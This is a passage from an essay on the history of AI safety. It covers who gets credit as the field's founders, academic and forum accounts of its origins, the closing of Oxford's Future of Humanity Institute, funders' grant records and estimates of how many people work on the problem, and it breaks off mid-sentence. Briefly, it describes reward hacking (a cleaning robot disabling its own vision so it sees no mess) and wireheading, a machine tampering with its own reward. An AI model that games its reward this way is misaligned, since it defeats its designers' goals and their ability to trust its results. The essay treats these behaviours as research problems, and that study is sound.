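Further correct forecasts raise this probability quickly. A group that is right twice, on unrelated matters, has a 72% chance of being the one with insight, and a third correct forecast raises that to 98%. If ten of the 100 groups had insight instead of one, a group that was right once would have a 64% chance of being among them.

Some early forecasters were wrong. Some of the first AI scientists expected human-level machines by the 1970s. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, predicted in 1997 that machines would overtake people within a couple of decades and threaten human existence. He warned of the danger early but got the date wrong, and nobody lists him as a founder.

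Ngo used to think that the early rationalists had "gotten lucky", but changed his mind partly because he came to see Thiel and Musk, who kept succeeding, as skilful. Repeated success is evidence of skill only if the successes are independent. If AI becomes powerful, it will also become valuable and governments will take notice, so someone who predicted all three has made something closer to one forecast than three. The forecasters also have to be independent of one another. One person who replied to Ngo counted about a dozen people who were at the same college between 2017 and 2020 and now work full time in AI safety. He suspected that they had got the idea from one another, which moved him somewhat towards luck as the explanation.

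It also matters what the founders were right about. They correctly expected machines of great and general ability when most academics did not. Other people appear to have been more accurate about how such machines would arrive. In his second essay, Ngo credits Christiano, whom he had placed in the second wave, with correctly arguing that progress would be much more gradual than Yudkowsky had predicted. In a discussion with Ngo in late 2021, Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who he said had made "something like an advance prediction about it". None of this settles whether a superhuman machine would kill everyone, which is the belief that the title of founder is most often used to support.

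Ngo himself rejects, in one case, the inference that a good forecast about AI shows a plan is sound. Christiano worked at OpenAI, and people took the success of his forecasts as evidence that OpenAI's strategy was sound. Ngo counts this among the things that went wrong. But he makes a similar inference when he says that MIRI's foresight should have brought it much more money. In both cases, the plan needs separate evidence.

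A scored record would help with much of this. Each forecaster would state in advance a probability, a date and a test of whether the event had happened, and somebody would count the misses along with the hits. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. With enough forecasts one could compare the founders with those who came later, and check whether people who did well on the speed of progress also did well on its dangers. The academics would have scores as well, and some would be poor. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, once likened worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

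Much of the material for such a record is missing. One LessWrong commenter could think of only two people, Legg and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had forecast today's rapid progress decades ahead with fairly precise dates. According to Ngo, Amodei wrote a document around 2018 setting out his view that computing power alone would take AI a long way, but never released it. In early 2023, a research group in Prague worked out several ways to make language models more capable and wrote none of them up, for fear of speeding up AI progress. One of its members complained that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". Somebody suggested posting such ideas in scrambled form and revealing them once others had caught up, which would prove who had them first. Another forum member had considered this but gave up because writing an idea out well enough to prove anything took too much work.

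## Academic histories and the search for recognition

Accounts of the field's origins from universities and learned societies can differ sharply from those on the forums. In January 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society founded in 1979, gave Stuart Russell a $25,000 prize, partly for "his leadership in creating the field of AI safety". The announcement, AAAI's *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), lists Turing, Wiener, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and Bostrom among those who had already noticed the central problem, but does not mention Yudkowsky or MIRI.

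AAAI credits Russell with dropping an assumption that most AI researchers had made since the 1950s, that a machine should have a fixed objective. He proposed a machine whose only aim is to further people's interests, but which starts out uncertain what those interests are and so has a reason to keep learning from people. The idea, which he calls an "assistance game", drew on his earlier research into how a machine could infer someone's aims from their behaviour. In this account, AI safety began when a computer scientist found a flaw in the foundations of his own subject.

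AAAI had already given Russell the Feigenbaum Prize in 2019 for his work on probabilistic reasoning and learning. The citation in CHAI's *Stuart Russell Receives AAAI Feignenbaum Prize* (2019) refers to his help in monitoring the nuclear test-ban treaty but does not mention AI safety. The two prizes have different purposes, so the omission is only weak evidence that AAAI's view of AI safety changed between the two awards.

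### From speculation to discipline

Burden et al. wrote their history partly to attract researchers. They end by warning that only hundreds of people work on the problem and offering newcomers "shovel-ready questions". Their history runs from speculation to formal reasoning to experiment. It resembles the account Gordon Allport gave social psychologists of their own field's progress towards science.

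This arrangement lets Burden et al. agree with sceptics about the past. They quote Turing's admission that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. They also say it was perfectly reasonable of the astronomer Martin Rees to compare belief in the singularity, a point at which technology advances too fast for anyone to understand, with belief in the Rapture. A doubtful academic can accept this and still join the field, because the criticism applies only to the years before 2000. Burden et al. are therefore drawing a boundary against their predecessors, unlike the scientists Gieryn described, who drew boundaries against contemporary rivals.

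They put Yudkowsky and Bostrom on the rigorous side of it, and credit Yudkowsky with moving the discussion towards decision theory and mathematics. But they never mention rationalists or effective altruists, only "online communities". They also leave out Russell, CHAI and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which is surprising in an account of how a subject became academic. They and AAAI both credit Turing and Bostrom, but the other people they credit are different.

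It is also unclear how academic the discipline was by 2023. At least nine of the chapter's 82 notes cite posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site where researchers publish without peer review, and much of the criticism that Burden et al. welcome as a sign of progress appeared in similar places. Ben Garfinkel, for example, spoke on a podcast when he questioned Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would lead a machine to gather resources. He pointed out that most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but aeroplanes fly with them all shut because designers choose the arrangement. Designers might likewise choose AI systems without the dangerous tendencies, even if most possible systems have them. Burden et al. found the evidence on this unclear. Their history is good evidence that people had begun to test the field's early arguments, but weaker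 evidence that they were doing so in universities.

### What machine learning researchers would accept

David Krueger's memoir, *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), covers some of the same years from inside a university. Krueger started a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He was already worried that AI could cause human extinction, and wanted to know whether the experts had good reasons not to be. He found that most of them had not thought about it.

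Krueger has a stake in how people tell this story. He believes he was the second person to enter AI research largely because of extinction risk. He thought he was the first until he learned that Owain Evans, who had once supervised him as an intern, had done so a couple of years earlier. He also founded Evitable, a non-profit that, according to Common Dreams' *David Krueger*, educates the public about the risks of AI. A memoir in which colleagues call him crazy and later come to agree with him is useful to a campaigner. His memory for dates is also fallible. He first wrote that Russell began speaking out after Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, then corrected this to say that Russell began at a conference panel in 2013.

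Still, Krueger recalls that people in his part of the field dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher, short for "good old-fashioned AI", meaning methods older than machine learning. The label was unfair, since Russell would later win the Feigenbaum Prize partly for his work on learning. But deep learning had just begun to overtake other methods, and its researchers saw little reason to defer to someone whose textbook predated their success.

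The memoir also reproduces an email that Krueger wrote at the time, which is better evidence than his memory. The open letter of January 2015 came with a document on research priorities. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors and a pioneer of deep learning, thought that such fears came from reading too much science fiction, and he sent his research group an article criticising the letter. Krueger replied that the priorities document was not urgent enough, and guessed that this was "a deliberate move to gain wider support". The argument ran to 66 replies. (Bengio now campaigns about the same risks.)

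Krueger remembers 2016 as the year when mockery gave way to polite indifference, and he gives part of the credit to one paper. In it, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended from a badly designed system. They used the example of an office cleaning robot:

- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (a negative side effect).
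- Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision (reward hacking).
- It has to decide what to throw away, but can't keep asking people whether they have lost anything (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

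Researchers could begin experiments on all five problems immediately. Amodei and colleagues held that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Near the end of the paper, they placed the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI in a "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. This is boundary-work, but people on both sides had helped with the paper. The acknowledgements list Holden Karnofsky, Krueger and Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the open letter, supported Christiano's share of the work.

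Workshop organisers made similar choices. *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016) is a call for papers for a workshop held that June at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In it, Jacob Steinhardt, one of Amodei's co-authors, asked how people could trust a system in unfamiliar conditions, and gave self-driving cars and automated surgery as examples. He helped organise a second workshop at the NIPS conference later that year, which NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* presents as a contribution to "reliability engineering". But Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which co-sponsored the second workshop, says in its own *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give people somewhere to publish, and that this one featured 29 papers on AI safety. A Future of Life Institute conference report also noted that the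 workshop had covered long-term problems. Each description was accurate and suited its readers, much as Tyndall's descriptions of science had suited his.

MIRI was courting some of the same people. It ran three weeks of talks and workshops at its Berkeley office that ended the day before ICML, according to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*. The White House and Carnegie Mellon University (2016) also held a workshop on AI safety and control that June, and their announcement gave the example of an autonomous car driving through roadworks on a rainy night. The word "safety" had become respectable before the fear of extinction had. One attendee reported in *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference* that people at the workshop generally did not regard long-term worries, such as whether humans could control AI, as serious.

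Krueger says researchers had to show their colleagues a "sanitized" version of AI safety that left out the extinction risk. He testified to Canada's parliament that the risk was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared talking about it would damage their careers. The documents from 2016 partly support him because they keep extinction in the background, but they don't show that anyone was afraid to mention it. In "Concrete Problems", Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's book and explained why they preferred practical problems, and some researchers probably just wanted questions they could test. The paper's emphasis also didn't settle what the field was about. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines AI safety as a field concerned with the long-term risks of AGI, yet calls "Concrete Problems" the field's landmark paper.

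*ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes a workshop intended to bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety. Its programme put fairness and reward hacking under the same heading because both depend on correctly specifying what a system is for.

Krueger attributes the larger change to language models. GPT-3 could do many things in 2020, but it took skill to make it do them, so getting a model to do what its user wanted became commercially valuable. Within a few years most machine learning researchers accepted alignment as a core technical problem, though many still rejected the idea that it threatened human survival. From 2021, and more often in 2022, established professors told Krueger that they had begun to fear extinction themselves. These are one man's impressions of his colleagues, but if they are right, the field gained more from its usefulness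 than from the early arguments or Russell's reputation. Researchers who took up alignment to improve a product had little need to know who had founded the field.

Many researchers remained unpersuaded. Krueger (2023) addressed them in *Facing ai extinction*, published in *New Scientist*, and cited Turing as a pioneer who had expected machines to take control. Turing is a useful forerunner to cite because AI researchers already regard him as one of their own.

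### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

A workshop paper can help a student get a job, and a university centre such as CHAI can offer one. Krueger became a professor at Cambridge and then at Montreal. But universities can withdraw their support, as Oxford did when it closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024.

The institute began in 2005 with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. It sat within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and helped bring outsiders' ideas into universities, a role that Ough (2025), in a chapter of *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, sees symbolized by Bostrom's joint work with Yudkowsky. Ough spoke to many former staff, but the faculty's chair declined to comment and the university sent only a short statement, so the chapter covers Oxford's side in much less detail than the institute's.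 Bostrom hosts the chapter on his own website.

The staff blamed bureaucracy and perhaps envy. In late 2020 the university stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after everybody had approved it. Early in the pandemic a team at the institute forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. The university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, so the team never extended them.

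The faculty had grievances too. The institute had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and it employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did the institute serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which the staff said was poorly received.

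In 1996 Bostrom sent an email in which he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. In January 2023 he learned that a critic was likely to publish the email, and he published it himself with an apology. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said that it was closing the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and that the email had played no part.

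Niel Bowerman, once the institute's assistant director, gave Ough a more basic explanation. The faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Its work on AI could therefore impress technology companies and the United Nations without earning much credit from the philosophers who controlled its administration.

Oxford withdrew its support from Bostrom's institute but continued to support research on the subject. In its statement, the university acknowledged the institute's important contribution to an emerging field and said it expected others at Oxford to continue the research. Within four months, it announced a new laboratory for work on AI and human flourishing, in the same faculty but with entirely different staff. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied related questions and employed one of effective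 altruism's founders, stayed open after Bostrom's institute closed. Ough calls it less zany and "more academically legible" than Bostrom's institute.

### Who belongs to AI safety

Which work a university accepts as AI safety depends on how the term is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three definitions. The Safety Conception, which they favour, covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field mainly or entirely to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception requires the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers say they accept the broad definition but act on a narrower one, treating work on bias or privacy as marginal. The choice of definition affects whose work researchers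 read, what funders support and which experts politicians consult.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by how well it explains what the field's research has in common, and by whether using it would reduce harm. The Catastrophic Conception does badly on explanation because researchers run most experiments on existing models. When a language model writes hate speech or gives instructions for making a bomb, it does so because its training text contained such things, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to different fields. On harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to what they call gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run similar experiments, and only one adds that the results should also hold for much more powerful systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that team's work would belong to the field, and people who add such a claim tend to share the field's outlook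 already.

A broader field could neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. This is true of the field they imagine, in which people rank every project by the harm it is likely to prevent, but such a field would reduce harm well almost by definition. People in real fields also follow fashion and funding, and a narrow definition can protect research on a danger that most colleagues dismiss, as most academics once dismissed alignment.

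Who counts as a founder also depends on how AI safety is defined. If AI safety is about catastrophe, Bostrom and Yudkowsky have a strong claim to be founders. Under the Engineering Conception, much of their work falls outside the field, because they argued about the goals of hypothetical machines. The Safety Conception includes them along with people who studied biased algorithms and privacy, and a field that broad probably had no single beginning.

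People may be able to work together on AI safety without agreeing on what it means. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) calls safety a "boundary object", something several communities can share while understanding it differently. The White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights counted discrimination as a safety problem, whereas a 2024 California bill focused on mass casualties and severe financial damage, so a model could satisfy one and fail the other. This vagueness makes cooperation easier, but it can hide disagreement about whom safety measures should protect.

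### Credit for the rationalists

Some academic accounts leave the rationalists out altogether, as AAAI did. One defence is that a scientific history should credit the work that later scientists used, and much of that work owes nothing to the rationalists. Wiener stated the basic problem in 1960. Amodei and colleagues cited a paper, then more than twenty years old, that urged AI researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people. They also found a large body of earlier machine learning research on safe exploration and distributional shift. Russell built his assistance games on his own earlier results. A historian who put Yudkowsky at the head of all this would be crediting him with other people's work. Leaving out a community that many academics distrust may also help them judge the arguments on their merits.

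The case against the omission is that it passes the ideas on under more respectable names. Amodei and colleagues found much less earlier machine learning research on reward hacking and side effects, and here they did draw on the people they called futurists. They credited MIRI with studying "wireheading", in which a machine tampers with its own reward, and cited an informal 2012 piece on low-impact machines by Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Ough adds that Christiano and Jan Leike helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback after a period at that institute. If recognition is a scientist's main reward, as Merton argued, leaving such people out denies them that reward. Critics who don't know that the rationalists were involved also cannot ask whether the rationalists' preoccupations shaped the choice of problems.

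When academics cite Bostrom, it is harder to tell laundering from ordinary credit. He often corresponded with Yudkowsky, so an academic who cites only Bostrom may be leaving out Yudkowsky's influence. But Bostrom was publishing on existential risk by 2002 and has his own claim to credit.

Whether an omission is fair depends on what the historian is describing. An account of research on distributional shift can reasonably leave out the rationalists, but an account of reward hacking probably can't. Leaving them out is hardest to justify in an account of how the field began, because MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were at work for years before CHAI opened. AAAI's prize announcement credited Russell with leadership in creating the field, though it was short and did say that "others" had noticed the problem. Amodei and colleagues had already named both organisations and described what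 each had done, even though they were trying to distance themselves from the futurists.

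## Grant records and the argument from neglect

Holden Karnofsky, who later directed grants for AI safety, at first refused to recommend one. He had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and supporters of the Singularity Institute kept asking him to assess it. He first wrote on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that he did not think donating to the Institute was a strong opportunity to do good. GiveWell (2011) then published a conversation in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, argued for the Institute. Tallinn appealed partly to Yudkowsky's reputation, repeating a Google researcher's advice that AI developers "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says".

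In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) set out three objections to the Institute's case. He thought that an all-powerful machine with carefully designed "Friendly" goals would still have a more than 90% chance of turning out disastrously, because its makers would be betting the world on an untested theory. He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool, in contrast to an agent, which carries out its own conclusions. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky saw no reason why very powerful AI could not work the same way. Finally, he thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless, since less general AI might change the world beyond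 recognition first.

He was just as critical of the organisation. It published little, and its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had not endorsed its specific views on the record. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, out of a budget of $541,080 for the year. Evidence such as commercial success, prestigious awards or clear innovations would have impressed him.

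Karnofsky's assessment gave the Institute no credit for starting early. He wrote that being the only organisation working on a cause was not a good reason to support it, and he advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund and wait for something better. He also rejected the argument that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made the Institute the best charity. Karnofsky (2016) later recalled that most of the supporters he met relied on this argument. By that reasoning, anyone could justify any request for money by promising a large enough benefit.

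Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, generally agreed either that Karnofsky's complaints were correct or that the Institute had not answered them clearly in writing. Other donors were easier to persuade. By 2015 the organisation, now called MIRI, was spending $1.65 million a year, about three times its 2009 budget.

### Musk's ten million dollars

The first large sum for academic research on AI safety came from Elon Musk, who gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, traces the gift to the open letter on research priorities and the many established researchers who signed it. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", Musk said, adding that he agreed with them. By his own account, the researchers' academic standing helped persuade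 him to give. But Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* five months earlier, so the signatures may only have made it easier to justify a gift he already wanted to make.

That July the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of this. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates the grant to August in *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* (2015). Open Philanthropy explained that this was the first call for proposals aimed explicitly at mainstream academics, and that it did not want talented applicants to be turned down and lose interest in the subject. It was not confident about which research would prove useful.

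The winners came from every camp. Russell, Christiano and Owain Evans each led a project on how machines could learn what people value, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI also won a grant. Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the existential risk centre at Cambridge shared £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). Open Philanthropy's staff attended the panel's final meeting and thought the panel had not unduly favoured either academics or the existing safety researchers.

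Some good academics dropped out for reasons unrelated to credit. The organisers told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and they capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for its own costs, at 15%. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that the grants were hardly large enough to justify the work of applying. Open Philanthropy had not been able to ask those who dropped out, but it suspected that this was why applicants from leading institutions withdrew some strong proposals between rounds, and why deep learning was under-represented among the winners.

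### MIRI and Berkeley

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which made its first grants to MIRI and to CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, in the same month. Good Ventures dates the MIRI grant to August 2016. The table lists these and several later grants to both organisations. Each yearly figure is the grant's total divided by its length in years.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Per year | Main stated reasons |
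|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | $500,000 | Early work on the problem; uncertainty about its research; few others working on it |
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 over five years | $1.1 million | Building an academic field; Russell's seniority and reputation |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years | $1.25 million | One outstanding researcher's review |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years | $1.3 million | Much as before; a committee set the sum |
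| November 2019 | CHAI | $200,000 over two years | $100,000 | Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers |
| April 2020 (announced) | MIRI | $7,703,750 over two years | $3.9 million | Much as before; a committee set the sum |
| January 2021 | CHAI | $11,955,246 over five years (as updated in 2024) | $2.4 million | More research and student training |

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work unusually thoroughly for the first grant. It asked MIRI for its five best recent results, which four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed. Daniel Dewey, a staff member at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers had found the work technically nontrivial but, with one clear exception, unimpressive. It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce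 in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because there was too little time for discussion.

The four advisers were Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt, who had just written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" together. They could be said to have founded the field in 2016, and they were judging MIRI, which could be said to have founded it in 2000. Nothing in the write-up suggests rivalry. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

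The reviews persuaded Open Philanthropy not to give MIRI $1.5 million a year, which would have met most of MIRI's needs. It still gave $500,000, in large part because MIRI had started early. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should get some support "in recognition of these contributions", meaning its part in publicising and sharpening the problem of giving machines human values, which it had written about in depth since 2001. Open Philanthropy also distrusted its own low opinion of the research, because MIRI had worked on the subject for many years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the work. It also thought that MIRI, having done good in unpredictable ways before, might do so again.

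This is the clearest case of a founding story influencing funding, since the funder gave the history as a reason for the grant. It described MIRI as relatively early and unusually thorough, but did not claim that MIRI came first. It also did not divide the $500,000 among its reasons, so nobody can tell how much was a reward for past work rather than a bet on future work. It considered any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year defensible, and chose the one it felt best signalled its attitude.

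Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way of communicating had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It gave no names or numbers to support this impression, but it talked regularly to both MIRI and mainstream researchers. It did not mention any dispute over who had been first.

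Open Philanthropy more than doubled its yearly support for MIRI in 2017. Open Philanthropy (2017) attributed the increase largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The unnamed reviewer was a researcher whom the machine learning community generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions on balance. It now mentioned MIRI's "history of work in this area" only as one item in a bracketed list. Merton described how famous scientists attract credit for themselves, but in this case the reviewer's reputation seems to have helped MIRI get funding.

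The reasoning behind the 2019 and 2020 grants is harder to follow. A committee for effective altruism support set the sums by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy added only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. MIRI (2020) called the 2020 grant its largest to date. Together with the remainder of the 2019 money, it would cover roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for two years. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

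Open Philanthropy (2016) based its case for funding CHAI on what a professor could do for AI safety. It expected an academic centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and work on it, and to establish the topic within machine learning. Its unfinished study of how philanthropists had built other fields suggested that successful efforts very commonly included funding new academic centres. It considered Russell more focused on the dangers of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of comparable seniority it knew of, and noted his good reputation throughout the field. It did not mention how early he had taken up the subject. It also gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one Open Philanthropy adviser would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation.

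Funding can also influence founding stories. When AAAI honoured Russell in 2025 for leadership in creating the field of AI safety, Open Philanthropy had been funding his centre for more than eight years, with the stated aim of establishing such a field. Russell's ideas were his own, and his earlier reputation attracted the grant. But such a grant also pays for the students and colleagues who later make someone look like a founder.

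The sums are not a ranking of the two institutions. In 2016 CHAI received more than twice as much per year as MIRI, but by 2020 MIRI was ahead. Each grant also depended on how much the recipient could spend and what other funding it could get. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. MIRI had little prospect of support from sources like DARPA or the Leverhulme Trust, and Open Philanthropy counted this in MIRI's favour.

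### FTX, the government and the missing files

The FTX Future Fund spent money faster and explained its grants less. It opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and its stated aim was to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its chief executive was Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI in 2016. By the end of June it had reported about $132 million in grants and investments across all its causes, including AI safety.

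The fund gave budgets to more than a hundred people, who recommended or made grants on its behalf. Personal reputation probably mattered a good deal there, but we can't tell from a line or two about each grant whose reputation mattered or why. That September the fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments, from anybody, that would change its staff's views about AI. FTX collapsed in November, before the fund could award the prizes. The staff resigned, and some grantees never received the money they had been promised.

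Public funding followed more ordinary scientific rules. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation, which supports basic research at American universities, announced a $20 million programme on "safe learning-enabled systems". The programme aimed for systems whose safety people could be highly confident of, and it excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving a system's general performance. The first awards, made that October, totalled $10.9 million. Other scientists judged the proposals, mainly on their expected results.

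However, Open Philanthropy paid for part of the NSF programme, and years of informal conversations with MIRI's staff had contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision to take up AI risk. MIRI may therefore have had some influence on this money too, without getting credit for it.

Funders' documents have obvious limits as evidence. Staff at MIRI, Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute reviewed the write-ups of their own grants before publication and could have asked for softer wording. A committee's combined judgement doesn't show what each member thought. Open Philanthropy also listed MIRI's closeness to its own values among the reasons for the 2016 grant, and it is hard to separate the influence of shared values from that of mutual friends.

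Rejected applications would be more useful than any of the published reasons. Around 260 applicants to the Future of Life Institute received no grant, and Open Philanthropy could not publish their proposals. A researcher with those proposals could compare applications of similar quality and see whether pioneers or professors did better than unknown people. The published record covers only successful applicants, so it can't show that being a pioneer or a professor improved anyone's chances.

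It is also unclear what would have happened without each grant. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects it helped the Future of Life Institute fund would have found money elsewhere. It knew of no other funder likely to give CHAI a substantial sum soon. But Russell had also applied to NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, and Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result. People who later cited such grants as proof of a coordinated campaign relied on the same incomplete records.

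### Who counts as working on the problem

Open Philanthropy's 2016 case for MIRI also relied on how few people were working on AI risk full time. Effective altruists use the term "neglectedness" for how little work a problem already receives. The first people to take up a problem can usually choose the most promising tasks, so each additional person tends to achieve less than the one before. This is consistent with what Karnofsky wrote in 2012, because neglect makes a good researcher more valuable but doesn't make a bad one useful.

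Anyone using the argument from neglect has to count the people already working on the problem. In 2017, 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, put the number at fewer than 100. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, had found such figures persuasive but later decided that they were too low. In his post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), he argued that the figures left out academics whose work helps with alignment even though they would not describe it that way. For example, people who study how to make a system robust to unfamiliar inputs may be helping even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

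Leech started with a rough figure of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then estimated what share of their work was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes existing systems safer. CS is the fraction of capability work that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. He then assumed that a unit of this academic work was 80% less effective than a unit aimed directly at the long-term problem.

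Invented percentages show how a small overlap can still matter. If C is 90%, S is 5%, CS is 5% and SL is 20%, the relevant share is 1.9%, or 1,710 of 90,000 academics. After the 80% discount, they count as 342 full-time specialists. Leech had counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and he knew that 37 of them were full time, so even a heavily discounted 1.9% would be a substantial addition. But nobody has measured SL, and halving it would halve the 342.

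Leech was confident that the academic contribution was notable and thought it was at least of the same order as that of the effective altruists, but he had little confidence in his particular numbers. He thought "maybe a third" of what he called effective altruist safety work was done at universities, and he counted CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute as effective altruist. His estimate of the academic contribution therefore excludes Russell, the founder in the academic account. Counting this way avoided double counting and kept the academic figure low, but it means that the estimate can't be used to determine which institutions did more.

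Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, thought there was roughly a 30% chance that Leech was about right. He thought alignment probably needed people who were deliberately trying to solve it, and guessed that the effective altruist side did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He took this as a reason for a much larger discount than 80%. Yet his estimate leaves 30% for everyone else, which is within the same order of magnitude. Shlegeris also pointed out that Leech had found nine notable academic contributions from two decades and had himself judged two pieces of effective altruist work from 2019 alone to be more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he had happened to come across.

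Another commenter observed that many academics study animals, but that it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare is not neglected. This is a good objection to counting everybody in a neighbouring subject, but a weaker one to Leech's estimate, since he gave most academics no weight and discounted the rest. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that nearly every cause gets unintended help from neighbouring research, so counting it makes AI safety a lower priority only if AI safety gets more of this help than other causes do. Leech didn't think his estimate should change the field's priority, because the field remained tiny compared with the effort to make AI more capable.

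Recent counts still mostly cover insiders. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023) put the number at about 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000. The most recent detailed count, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. It counted staff at organisations known for AI safety. A researcher at CHAI soon objected that many academics working on safety do not use the "AI safety" label, and that his own centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 counted.

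The effect of leaving people out is easiest to see with a formula. Suppose that the total benefit of research grows with the logarithm of N, the number of researchers:

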